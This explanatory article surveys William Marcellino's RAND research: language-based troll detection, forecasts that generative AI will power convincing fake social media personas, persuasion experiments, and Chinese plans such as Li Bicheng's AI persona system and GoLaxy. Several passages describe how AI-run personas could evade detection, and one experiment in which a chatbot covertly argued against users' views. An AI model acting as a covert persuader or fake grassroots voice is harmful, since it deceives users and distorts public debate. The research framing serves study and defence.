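# William Marcellino on generative AI and social media manipulation

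## Marcellino's background and his earlier work on detecting online manipulation

William (Bill) Marcellino is a linguist and senior behavioural scientist at RAND, a nonprofit policy research organisation in the United States. Much of his work examines how to find fake social media accounts, which groups they address and how they imitate the people around them. In September 2023, he and four co-authors argued in *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media Manipulation 3.0* (Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga et al., 2023) that generative AI would let states run large networks of fake accounts that pass for ordinary people. His earlier studies matter to that argument because they record what such accounts looked like when humans still had to write the posts, and which habits gave them away.

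The 2023 paper defines *social media manipulation* as artificial intervention by any state or private group, foreign or domestic, to influence discussion on social media. One form is *astroturfing*, which means faking grassroots support by hiding who is behind the messages. In a RAND interview that spring, *AI, ChatGPT, and Language as Technology* (2023), Marcellino described it as propaganda "giving the sense that lots of people believe a sentiment" when they do not. An *influence operation* is any organised effort to shape what a target audience believes, discusses or does, and need not involve social media.

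A *social bot* is an account run wholly or partly by software. In Marcellino's election research, a *troll* is a fake persona, typically run by a person, in a political manipulation campaign, not just anyone who picks fights online. *Generative AI* means models that produce text, images, audio or video, usually from a written request. A *large language model* (LLM) is a generative model that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. A *synthetic persona* is an invented online person whose posts, pictures and replies are all machine-generated.

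### From the Marines to RAND-Lex

Marcellino served in the US Marine Corps as an enlisted rifleman and as a tank officer, and holds a PhD in rhetoric from Carnegie Mellon University, according to Poynter's biography, *Bill Marcellino*. He trained in sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies between social groups, and in corpus linguistics, which involves counting patterns in very large collections of text. Sociolinguists often live among the speakers they study, and Marcellino spent six months with a company of Marines to learn how they talk, joining them on obstacle courses and 15-mile hikes, according to RAND's *Big Data, Big Questions* (2017).

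Marcellino joined RAND in 2010 and shared an office there with Zev Winkelman, a computer scientist. They found they were approaching the same problems in opposite ways, and they wrote RAND-Lex, a program for analysing large amounts of text. Its first version compared a collection of text with a baseline and picked out the words that appeared more often than expected. In a transcript of a health-care debate, these might be "single-payer" and "preexisting", even if other words appeared more often.

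This is a simple technique but it can do a lot. When RAND researchers ran millions of Arabic tweets through the program, they found that supporters of the Islamic State almost always used the group's full name, while opponents preferred the belittling abbreviation Daesh. Opponents outnumbered supporters six to one. For a study of Egypt, Marcellino, Cragin and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Popular Resonance of Daesh's Propaganda*, used 6,210,354 tweets. The researchers first extracted the group's distinctive vocabulary from its speeches and articles, then searched for the same words among Egyptian users. By RAND's account only 1 or 2 per cent were borrowing them, though the number grew over the months of the study. (Borrowing a group's words is of course weaker evidence than supporting it.)

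A later version added *stance*, the attitude a text expresses as opposed to its topic. For this, the program uses expert dictionaries from DocuScope, a Carnegie Mellon taxonomy, to sort words and phrases into rhetorical categories such as certainty and uncertainty, past and future, or social goods and social ills. A book chapter, *Public policy research applications*, describes RAND's uses of DocuScope, from survey answers by US special forces operators to conspiracy theories on social media.

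More recently, Marcellino has turned to building language tools. In the 2023 interview with RAND, he described a small ChatGPT-like model for the US Army, a joint project with Winkelman and Peter Schirmer, that was meant to talk like a soldier and understand Army doctrine and culture. He had been a somewhat mischievous junior Marine, and he wanted the model to hold up against similarly mischievous users. By February 2026, he was directing the development of RAND's AI tools. His examples in RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026) include software that helps researchers design wargames, search thousands of RAND reports, and find common patterns across a hundred or more interview transcripts.

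### Finding trolls by their language

Before LLMs, researchers looking for fake accounts mostly examined who interacted with whom, how often an account posted, and what its text had in common with other text. Marcellino combined these approaches. An early example is his study, with Krystyna Marcinek, Stephanie Pezard and Miriam Matthews, of Russian information efforts around the 2018 football World Cup. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy writes in *RAND Recommends New Methods for Combating Disinformation* that the study adapted existing network and text analysis to find large campaigns, while other work identified small pieces of them. The aim, according to RAND's *Detecting Malign or Subversive Information Efforts over Social Media*, was to catch a campaign while it was still running.

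*Human–machine detection of online-based malign information* (Marcellino, Cox and colleagues, 2020), a study for the UK Ministry of Defence, best shows the language side of the method. It started from accounts already known to be fake. The US House Intelligence Committee had published a list of Twitter handles belonging to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory", and researchers at Clemson University had sorted them by type, including left-wing and right-wing trolls. The RAND team extracted the trolls' key terms and used them to collect English-language tweets from 2015 to 2017. They assumed, correctly, that this would lead back to the conversations the trolls had entered. Of the roughly 1.9 million accounts collected, about 1.8 million fell into two large camps, one supporting Hillary Clinton and the other Donald Trump.

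The team then had 775 known trolls to compare with the ordinary partisans around them. They combined each account's tweets and split them into chunks of about 1,000 words, because stance measurements become unreliable in much shorter texts. They scored each chunk on every stance category. A term-based model would treat "illegal immigration" and "murder" as unrelated, but the stance dictionaries classify both as public vices, so a troll's habit of complaint remains visible when the topic changes. The team then trained a random forest, an algorithm that takes a majority vote among many small decision trees. They chose it over a more powerful neural network because they wanted to see why their model worked.

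The model scored 87 per cent at telling trolls from authentic users, on a measure that accounts for both missed trolls and false accusations. The score fell to 71 per cent when it also had to tell liberal from conservative accounts. It did slightly worse on the liberal side, where authentic users wrote more uniformly and the trolls' language was closer to theirs. Conservative talk was more varied, and the trolls reproduced only the angry complaints about immigration and Islamic terrorism, making little attempt at the more libertarian talk about courts and the Constitution. On both sides, the trolls copied the most confrontational users.

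These scores are good for a pilot, but not good enough for identifying individual trolls. Trolls made up well under one in a thousand accounts in this collection. A model that wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of the authentic users would flag about 19,000 of them, along with at most 775 trolls.

### The 2020 election study

Marcellino's next study, *Foreign Interference in the 2020 Election*, faced this difficulty. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services wanted to know whether anyone was interfering in the presidential election, and Marcellino, Johnson and colleagues tried to find out before the vote. They collected 2.2 million tweets from 630,391 accounts, posted between 1 January and 6 May 2020, that mentioned the election and, in most cases, one of the leading candidates.

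To group the accounts, RAND-Lex first linked any two where one had mentioned or retweeted the other. A standard algorithm (Louvain modularity) then put accounts that interacted frequently into the same community. The researchers pooled each community's tweets and compared its vocabulary with that of all the other communities, looking for over-used words and words that habitually appeared close together. Analysts read these in context and named each community. The eleven communities they labelled ranged from Pro-Biden, with 159,576 accounts, to Pro-Buttigieg, with 1,889.

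Besides describing the accounts, the grouping could help identify odd ones. A few hundred odd accounts are hard to spot among 630,000, but they may stand out if most of them are in the same two or three communities.

The team again trained the troll detector on known Russian trolls from 2016. This time they tried using the meaning of the words, as captured by a small neural language model, along with the stance scores and each account's number of followers, retweets and friends (accounts it followed). The score in the table is the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The third column is calculated from the counts of correct and incorrect classifications that Marcellino and colleagues published.

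| Evidence in the model | Score on 2015–2016 test data | Flagged texts that really came from trolls | 2020 accounts labelled as trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 0.80 | 69% | about 26% |
| Stance | 0.81 | 70% | 54% |
| Word meaning and stance | 0.97 | 95% | 47% |
| Word meaning and account data | 0.58 | 43% | about 10% |

The model that was nearly perfect on the old data labelled almost half of the 2020 accounts as trolls, which cannot be right. The researchers attribute this to having every tweet from the 2016 trolls but only the election tweets from the 2020 accounts, since people arguing about an election sound like trolls. Nearly 600,000 of the accounts had fewer than ten tweets in the collection. The team therefore used the last model in the table, whose scores were distributed similarly in both data sets. The researchers write in the main text that it "performed at a slightly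 lower level", which seems to understate a fall from 0.97 to 0.58, but they report that the other models led to virtually identical conclusions.

They also stopped treating the output as conclusive. Instead, they ranked the accounts by score and checked which communities the top 5 per cent belonged to. If the scores were random, about 5 per cent of each community would have been in that group. The actual shares were 8.1 per cent of the Pro-Trump community, 6.3 per cent of a Libertarian one, and 6.0 per cent of an anti-Trump community focused on impeachment and Russian collusion.

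While inspecting high-scoring accounts by hand, the team also noticed that many were extremely well connected, yet hardly anyone responded to them. The researchers called these accounts *superconnectors* and defined them as having more than 4,500 friends and fewer than 1.2 followers per friend. In the Pro-Trump community, 21.3 per cent of accounts met the definition, as did about 11 per cent in the impeachment and Pro-Biden communities, compared with 2.4 per cent in a sample of people tweeting about sport, films and games.

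Some of these accounts seemed to push particular hashtags. People who tweeted #caucusforbernie generally also used many other popular hashtags. But #berniewon, which appeared around the Nevada caucuses, came largely from accounts that used no others, and many of those accounts had high troll scores. Superconnectors in the Pro-Trump community spread the misspelled #buttigeig, attached to a conspiracy theory about Joe Biden's son.

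Marcellino and colleagues found a coordinated, likely foreign effort that matched Russian tactics, though they could not attribute it to a specific actor. RAND's press release, *Coordinated Efforts on Twitter to Interfere in the U.S. Presidential Election Are Likely Foreign* (2020), publicized the finding in October and recommended telling Americans about the tactics and the target audiences.

The concentration of odd accounts in a few communities is evidence that something unusual was going on there. Coordination is a plausible explanation, but partisans who agree to follow each other back would also end up with thousands of friends and about as many followers. The claim that the activity was foreign is the weakest. It rests largely on resemblance to Russian behaviour in 2016, and some of that resemblance was built in because the detector was trained on Russian trolls from that year. The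 authors acknowledge that they may have found someone imitating those tactics.

The manual check is less helpful than it first appears. According to the main text, only two of 130 high-scoring accounts seemed to belong to real people, but the technical appendix mentions "a significant number of false positives". The inspectors were looking for constant retweeting, no original posts and no talk of family or hobbies, and a very devoted partisan could fit that description. One account tweeted or retweeted 2,846 times in a week and then went silent, which is strange, but the study did not examine whether humans or software ran the accounts it found.

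The two studies relied on distinctive vocabulary and stance, links between accounts, lopsided account statistics, and repetition, especially constant retweets and single hashtags. Several of these signals exist because writing takes effort. An operator with many accounts to fill will retweet instead of writing new posts, and will imitate the part of a community that is loudest and easiest to copy. The 2023 paper, whose title refers to a third generation of manipulation, starts from the possibility that an LLM removes that constraint.

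### Works and interviews on generative AI and manipulation

- **12 May 2023:** *AI, ChatGPT, and Language as Technology*, an interview with RAND. Marcellino alone.
- **September 2023:** *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media Manipulation 3.0*, the RAND paper. Joint, with Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Amanda Kerrigan, Lev Navarre Chao and Jackson Smith.
- **October 2023:** Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino (2023), *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation*, a commentary for *Time*. Joint.
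- **5 November 2024:** Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Marcellino and Narayanan (2024), *Generative AI's Potential Role in Information Warfare*, a video on how the Chinese military might use generative AI against Taiwan's democracy. Joint.
- **12 February 2026:** *What to Expect from AI in 2026*, an interview with RAND, mostly about AI in general. Marcellino alone.

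## How generative AI was expected to change fake grassroots campaigns

In *The Rise of Generative AI* (2023), Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues expected that the effort of writing posts would no longer limit what fake accounts could do. They drafted the paper in February 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's release.

### Three generations of manipulation

The authors divide social media manipulation into three generations by the technology behind the fake content. Generation 1.0 dates from about 2010 and used simple programs to post text that people had mostly written. These bots posted continuously and could not hold a conversation, so they were easy to spot. The authors call their output "crudefakes".

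Generation 2.0 added early machine learning. Bots could take material from the internet to fill out their profiles, post during a person's waking hours, and respond to other users in a limited way. Deepfakes, which are fabricated videos of real people, also belong to this generation. In one from 2022, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared to tell Ukrainian forces to surrender. A careful viewer could usually recognise such a video by its badly synchronised lips, odd skin or fixed forward stare.

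Generation 3.0 uses generative AI to produce very large quantities of text and images for a particular audience. An LLM might also plan the campaign, deciding what to post and when. The boundary with generation 2.0 is somewhat blurry, since the models behind many deepfakes are generative too. The authors acknowledge this and reserve generation 3.0 for LLMs and the newer image models.

Their central claim is that generation 3.0 makes the messenger much more plausible but improves the message only a little. People could already write a good false news story, but they could not maintain a convincing life for each of a hundred thousand accounts. The authors ask readers to imagine a fake online friend, possibly one of thousands, who supports the same team, mentions a restaurant they visited with their spouse, posts a picture of the dog on the living-room rug, writes in "Pittsburghese" or Southern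 American English, and now and then shares a political opinion.

Such accounts would avoid a weakness of the Russian trolls of 2016, because an LLM can imitate a community's calmer members as easily as its loudest. For the 2023 paper, the authors asked ChatGPT, without giving it any examples, for tweets in Southern American English from fans of NASCAR, the American car-racing series. It produced a plausible post about a favourite driver. This is weak evidence, because one good tweet is much easier to produce than a persona that stays consistent for months.

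### The four expected changes

In generation 2.0, operators had to choose between paying people to run convincing accounts and saving on labour with less convincing ones. Marcellino and colleagues expected generative AI to largely end this trade-off. They named four changes: greater authenticity, the replacement of human labour, larger scale at lower cost, and harder detection.

Authenticity means an account can give relevant replies and post pictures that suit its supposed owner. The authors limited this claim to short exchanges and thought a longer conversation might still expose the software. If short exchanges are good enough, the operator no longer needs most of the human writers and can add accounts without hiring. Russia's interference in 2016 had concentrated on key groups and swing states. The authors thought that by 2024 a campaign might be able to address the whole United States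 with tailored content.

Platforms had often identified fake networks by their repeated text. Generative AI makes detection harder because it can word the same opinion differently for each account, so the accounts look much like real people who agree. The authors expected an arms race between generation and detection, and they judged in 2023 that detection was behind.

These changes mostly concern *content generation*, such as writing the propaganda. *Content delivery* means getting people to read it. Russian operators had used bot networks for delivery since at least 2012 and Chinese operators since at least 2014, and the authors considered convincing content the bigger obstacle. They expected operators to keep obtaining fake accounts the same way, and wrote that this had never been much of a hurdle. Later in the paper, however, they suggested that delivery may become the limiting factor.

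Both statements can be true. An operator needs few good accounts when good content is hard to produce, but once content is easy to produce, accounts and attention become scarce. Hardly anyone responded to the "superconnectors" in the 2020 election study. More natural posts might have drawn more responses, and the authors expected authentic-sounding content to spread further, but this was a conjecture about how readers would react, and judging the quality of the text cannot settle it.

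### What an automated network costs

On scale, the authors made a stronger claim than they needed to. After the initial expense of customising and deploying a network, they wrote, "the costs do not increase as you scale". A simple model can test this. Suppose that human labour costs *c* per account, while an automated network costs *F* to set up and a small amount *v* for each account. For *n* accounts, the human operation costs *cn* and the automated one costs *F + vn*. As long as *c* is greater than *v*, automation is cheaper once

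*n > F / (c − v)*.

The following figures are hypothetical. If *c* is $500 a year, *v* is $10 a year and *F* is $49,000, the two methods cost the same at 100 accounts.

| Accounts | Human labour, first year | Automated network, first year | Automated cost per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $25,000 | $49,500 | $990 |
| 100 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $500 |
| 10,000 | $5,000,000 | $149,000 | $14.90 |

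The automated network's costs do rise with scale, roughly tripling between 100 and 10,000 accounts. The authors' statement is literally true only if *v* is zero. The cost per account falls as the network grows, approaching *v*, which is still an enormous advantage. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino described the cost better in their October 2023 commentary, calling it "relatively fixed".

In the model, delivery costs also affect whether automation saves money. Besides computing, *v* has to cover replacing the accounts that a platform removes and paying anyone who checks the output. If these expenses raised *v* to $400, the operator would need 490 accounts to break even instead of 100. If *v* reached *c*, automation would never be cheaper.

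The prices that Marcellino and his co-authors mention are hard to apply to fake grassroots campaigns. In the 2023 paper, they put the development of GPT-4 at a reported $100 million and guessed that running ChatGPT might cost $100,000 a day. Those are the costs of building a leading model and serving it to the public, but a manipulator could adapt an existing model instead. In the commentary, they cite a developer known as Nea Paw, who spent $400 on an autonomous account that posted fabricated material with links to news outlets. That figure shows how cheap a demonstration can be, but it doesn't include the cost of finding an audience.

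### Which tactics would grow or shrink

Marcellino and colleagues also went through common manipulation tactics and estimated how generative AI would affect each.

| Tactic | What it involves | Forecast | Their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astroturfing with bots | Many fake accounts simulate broad agreement | Grow dramatically | Unique, convincing content becomes far cheaper and harder to detect |
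| Gaming algorithms | Exploiting search rankings or hashtags to promote content | Grow | Large synthetic networks can exploit it, perhaps with human expertise |
| Advertising | Paying to promote a cause | Possibly shrink | Astroturfing becomes so much cheaper |
| Cheapfakes | Simple edits, or real images in a false context | Possibly shrink | Custom-made images become cheaper and better |
| Memes | Easily shared images and slogans | Uncertain | Production speeds up, but good ones may need human insight |
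| Misleading infographics | False information in a professional-looking graphic | Uncertain | Production speeds up, but good ones may need human insight |

For Chinese campaigns against Taiwan, they added four tactics that generative AI would help: impersonation, flooding search results for a chosen term, swarming comment sections, and inventing personal testimonials.

The forecast for advertising looks like the weakest of these. Operators buy advertisements to get attention, while generative AI mainly makes content cheaper. An operator with unlimited good posts and no readers might well spend more on advertising. The human-run Chinese network that Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino discuss in the commentary had spent about $3,000 on advertisements to promote its posts.

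### The limits of language models

The paper acknowledged that LLMs often wrote things that were false or out of place, and that image models drew hands with seven fingers. The models could consider only a limited amount of text at once, because doubling the input quadruples the computing required. Some of these limits were already easing. While the paper was being written, the amount of text a model could take in rose from between two and four pages to a reported 40.

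They also held that LLMs had no understanding of what they wrote. Marcellino still held a version of this view in February 2026, when he told RAND that LLMs are "brittle". He said that they find patterns but have no memory and cannot handle symbolic thought, so they will always fail as a problem becomes more complex. In his view, they can learn the patterns in millions of worked examples but cannot "do" mathematics. He acknowledged that a model can win gold in a mathematics competition, but said it can then generate the claim that joining a video call puts a person in two places at once.

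The claim about mathematics has not held up. By late 2026, AI-assisted proofs had settled long-open problems, and it is hard to call that anything other than doing mathematics. The broader observation that a model can be brilliant at one task and foolish at another does not depend on that example.

It is also compatible with his 2023 remark to RAND that LLMs "have exhibited agentic behavior". He meant that they can devise a course of action, carry it out, evaluate the result and try again until they reach a goal, but a system can do all this and still make mistakes that no person would make. How much such mistakes matter in social media manipulation depends on the job. A persona chatting about last night's game can be wrong about many things without arousing suspicion, while an LLM that coordinates thousands of accounts for months has many more opportunities to do something strange.

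### Experiments on AI persuasion

The most important limit that Marcellino and colleagues conceded was that they did not know how much effect social media campaigns have, however convincing the accounts. Some research had found that such campaigns do not change strongly held opinions, and a set of pro-Western campaigns attributed to the US government had achieved little. Marcellino and colleagues replied that America's adversaries clearly believe in these operations. This is weak evidence, because governments can spend money for years on things that do not work. More than half a million Facebook users followed at least one account in the Chinese network discussed in the October commentary, yet Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino judged its real-world results to be "marginal".

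More recent experiments provide strong evidence that AI can persuade people who talk to it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. Each person talked to an AI model or a human without being told which. In three of the four experiments, participants rated a UK policy position on a 100-point scale, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

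Relative to that group, ordinary members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person over the control group, and AI raised them by about 21 pence.

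AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them. Social media posts and replies are usually short, so a fake persona would probably lose much of this advantage. It could still match a skilled human at a fraction of the price, and the 2023 paper predicted something closer to that than to superhuman messages.

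The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect among those who responded had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month. In that study, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single AI-written message, depending on the model. Personas that can reply may therefore be more useful to a manipulator than bots that only post, provided people are willing to talk to them.

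The laboratory results are hard to apply here because Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to have a conversation, and they acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained attention is difficult to obtain elsewhere. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot for the same period, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

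Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, for the one open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users stay for a whole argument.

A persona that mostly talks about sport and occasionally mentions politics is much more like the covert chatbot than a debate. Unlike the chatbot, a persona can raise a subject without being asked, but its readers can scroll past, and the experiment gives good reason to expect any one such account to have a very small effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside of studies. That lack of evidence counts against very large effects,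 but small ones would be difficult to see in an election result.

### Persuading one person and faking a majority

The experiments described so far measure whether one speaker can change another person's opinion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Astroturfing is manipulation in this sense, because its operator lies about how many people hold a view. The lie can succeed without changing anyone's opinion of the issue, in ways that a survey of personal opinions would miss. A person who wrongly thinks most neighbours disagree may keep quiet, and a politician may abandon a policy that is actually popular.

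*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) argues that coordinated AI agents could create a "synthetic consensus" far more convincingly than older bots that repeat the same messages. This claim needs testing. The obvious experiment would show people a feed full of posts by fake citizens and then ask them what they thought the public believed. Several recent studies address the question less directly.

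The closest study is Lee and Lee's *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), in which 127 people from the UK and the US joined group chats with three AI agents. For some participants, all three agents disagreed with them throughout. For others, only one agent disagreed, or the disagreement spread from one agent to all three. On factual questions, unanimous disagreement changed opinions fastest and most. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the changes were smaller and less consistent. If this holds on social media, a false majority would change people's minds more about a rumour than about an unpopular policy.

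Some participants in the study by Lee and Lee became suspicious when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, and held their original view more firmly. This partly supports the 2023 paper's emphasis on the messenger, since accounts that sound like separate people might avoid that reaction. But the sessions lasted only about half an hour, and three agents in a chat window are not much like a crowd of apparent strangers.

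*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that LLM agents can also change the conventions that groups of people settle on, even when the agents have no special role. The strength of the consensus rose and fell as the agents' share of the group changed, in ways that would be difficult to predict from one-to-one conversations. The conventions were shared expressions, not political views, but the finding is a reason to doubt that multiplying the effect of one fake account would give the effect of a thousand.

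In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from either an account that looked human or one that was plainly a bot. Their sample of 2,442 posts and comments included a control group that received no award. Awards from either account did not make people post more, and awards that a bot said it had given by lottery seemed to make them post slightly less. Recipients were more likely to reply to the account that looked human. Oda and colleagues avoided political subjects, and they caution that users who are not influenced by a simple reward may be less resistant to software that can hold a human conversation.

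## China's plans for AI-run accounts and what has been observed since

Any government could run networks of synthetic personas, but Marcellino and colleagues used China as their main example because its leaders had stated the aim and its military researchers had published a good deal about how to achieve it. In 2019, General Secretary Xi Jinping urged officials to study how AI could help them guide public opinion. In May 2021, he told the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo that China should create a favourable climate of opinion abroad, partly by tailoring its propaganda to particular audiences.

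The People's Liberation Army (PLA) takes part in this work because it is the armed wing of the Party, and its first duty is to keep the Party in power. PLA researchers routinely complain that they lack staff who know foreign languages and understand other cultures. Translation software helps with the languages, but the cultural problem is harder, partly because China's own "Great Firewall", which blocks foreign websites, keeps Chinese operators from learning how Americans talk to each other online. Marcellino and colleagues thought LLMs could fill this gap.

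Chinese military writers have discussed "synthetic information" since at least 2005, long before LLMs. The term means false content built partly from genuine material, such as a video of an enemy leader giving false orders to troops. In 2018, researchers at Base 311, the PLA's only known unit dedicated to influence operations, published what Marcellino and colleagues take to be a guide to manipulating Facebook. It recommends joining existing communities, chatting about harmless subjects, and introducing politics only when the time is right. This approach is very similar to the fake online friend in the 2023 paper.

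In a 2022 article, PLA researchers proposed a cruder plan to flood an opponent's network with posts from social bots. Flooding takes many accounts, but they don't have to be convincing, so only the patient approach depends on generative AI.

In *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, his testimony to a US congressional commission, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) reports that PLA writers seem to have paid little attention to ChatGPT until March 2023. Some then became enthusiastic. Researchers at an institute that supplies command systems to the PLA described bots with personalities and political positions that could hold long conversations. Others thought full military use was still far off, because the PLA lacked suitable training data and people would not trust a model they could not inspect. Much of the writing was about the risk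 that the United States would use generative AI against the Party.

### Li Bicheng's proposed system

Li Bicheng was the researcher who most interested the RAND authors. He spent his career at PLA research institutions and now gives his affiliation as Huaqiao University, but he still writes with PLA researchers and receives PLA funding. By 2016, he was designing a system for what he called "online public opinion struggle". In a 2019 article, whose co-authors included a Base 311 researcher, he complained that automated posts showed no sign of their supposed author's personality, occupation or age, so platforms easily found and deleted them. He proposed a network of AI-controlled personas instead.

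The system had five functions. Marcellino and colleagues were confident that generative AI would help with the writing, and more tentative about the rest.

| Function in Li's proposal | What the authors expected of LLMs in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Receive reports on public opinion, and orders, from a command centre | No role suggested |
| Write posts with a chosen topic, tone and character | Would help |
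| Adjust timing and methods as opinion changes | Might help |
| Publish in keeping with each persona's habits | Might help |
| Coordinate several AI agents | Might help |

Li had described a use for LLMs before suitable ones existed. His own work on emotional text generation, published in January 2023, used only a version of BERT, an older Google language model. Marcellino and colleagues classed the work as generation 2.0.

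Marcellino and four colleagues returned to Li in a 183-page study called *Dr. Li Bicheng, or How China Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Social Media Manipulation* (Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga et al., 2024). The report divides China's activity on foreign social media into three periods: renewed enthusiasm for online propaganda from 2013 to 2016, early experiments in 2017 and 2018, and a "full embrace" from 2019. It draws on more than 220 Chinese-language journal articles, according to Yang's *Chinese Military Aims to Use AI to Boost Disinformation Campaigns* (2024).

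By this time, Li had a six-step process: gather information, choose a medium, write the posts, time them, spread them widely, and build on the result. He wanted AI to take over from the "50 Cent Army", China's paid and volunteer online commentators, whose work he considered inefficient. Humans would still supervise the system, according to The Washington Times (2024). Chinese researchers were also building a simulated social network, which they called a "supernetwork", to test whether machine-written posts would move opinion in the intended direction.

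The report's technical evaluation concluded that existing LLMs were good enough to run Li's system and that China probably had the capacity to put it into operation. The claim about LLMs is believable, since the system mostly needs fluent short posts and some scheduling. But the system would also need readers and accounts that survive a platform's efforts to remove them, and a capable model does not provide either. The supernetwork cannot show whether the posts would persuade real people, because its simulated citizens change their minds according to rules that the researchers chose. In 2023, Li also wrote that automated posting was still inefficient and that the work still relied on people, which suggests that the system was not close to deployment.

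### The Taiwan example

Marcellino and colleagues expected any improvement to show up early in Taiwan, where Beijing has often tried out its methods. The Party claims the island and tries to help politicians it sees as more open to unification. In 2018, Taiwan's government accused the PLA of using fake accounts to interfere in local elections. Later campaigns used content farms (websites that churn out false or misleading stories), bought established Taiwanese accounts, and paid influencers.

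These efforts did little to change the 2020 election, although one study cited in the 2023 paper found that they worsened political polarisation. They had little effect partly because the posts were easy to spot. Some used the mainland's simplified Chinese characters instead of Taiwan's traditional ones. Marcellino and colleagues argued that a model adapted to Taiwanese social media would sound local, and that many custom-made fakes might overwhelm the government's efforts to debunk them.

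Software could convert simplified characters to traditional ones long before ChatGPT, so an operator who still got them wrong was probably careless or had little reason to care. Generative AI does not fix carelessness or give operators a reason to care.

In 2023, Marcellino and his co-authors acknowledged that they had no evidence of Beijing using generative AI to write and publish social media posts. They knew of AI-made profile pictures and of synthetic presenters made by a British company, but they counted both as generation 2.0. When he testified in February 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga still had no direct evidence that the PLA had adopted generative AI for influence operations. Other parts of the Chinese state seemed to be further ahead in using it. Taiwanese officials had accused the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, of making videos with AI voice-overs and fake hosts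 to attack President Tsai Ing-wen before the January 2024 election. The videos reportedly attracted little attention.

### From published articles to intentions

It is unclear how much journal articles reveal about military plans, but they are good evidence of what the researchers knew and which problems they wanted to solve. The Base 311 articles are more informative than Li's because they came from a unit that conducts operations. One Base 311 article, from October 2018, discussed the equipment such operations would need and named platforms popular in Taiwan, a month before the elections in which Taiwan alleged interference.

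But an article does not prove that a commander read it, or funded or used the system it proposes. Researchers everywhere propose far more systems than anyone builds. Counting articles can also overstate interest, since Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that two sets of authors had reprinted their own articles on ChatGPT within months. The link to the 2018 elections is weaker than it looks, because Taiwan published no specific evidence for its accusation against the PLA.

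Beauchamp-Mustafaga defends the method by distinguishing the "inputs" to Chinese influence operations, such as strategy and research, from the "outputs" that outsiders observe. He argues that inferring intentions from outputs alone means reverse-engineering them afterwards from incomplete evidence. He and Jessica Drun made a similar case in *Exploring Chinese Military Thinking on Social Media Manipulation Against Taiwan* (2021), complaining that other analysts focused on the impact of disinformation and overlooked how the Party had planned it.

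This is a reasonable defence of reading the articles, which did alert the RAND authors early to the idea of AI-run personae, but researchers still need to check the inputs against outputs. Beauchamp-Mustafaga gives three possible reasons why he found no PLA use of generative AI: open sources may have missed it, the PLA may have been slow, or it may have decided the technology was not worth pursuing. He notes that researchers in the PLA's Strategic Support Force, who would probably support such a project, had published little about it. To his credit, he treats this as a sign of inactivity, but a secret project would also produce few publications. The writings are therefore strong evidence that some PLA researchers wanted this capability, but weak evidence that the PLA had it.

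He also suggests that Chinese officials may keep wasting money on ineffective influence operations because they think Xi wants them.

### GoLaxy

Since then, the best view of the inputs has come from internal documents of GoLaxy, a Beijing company, rather than from a military journal. Researchers at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy, and its clients have included the Ministry of State Security. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) described the documents, which a disgruntled employee appears to have leaked. They run to 399 pages, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

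In the documents, GoLaxy claims that its Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, can follow political debates, target individual users, write high-quality content and counter-attack quickly. These capabilities broadly match Li's proposal. GoLaxy also claimed to hold profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress. For a campaign in support of Hong Kong's 2020 national security law, it identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and then sent out posts playing down opposition to the law. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, it recommended messages that would exploit divisions among voters.

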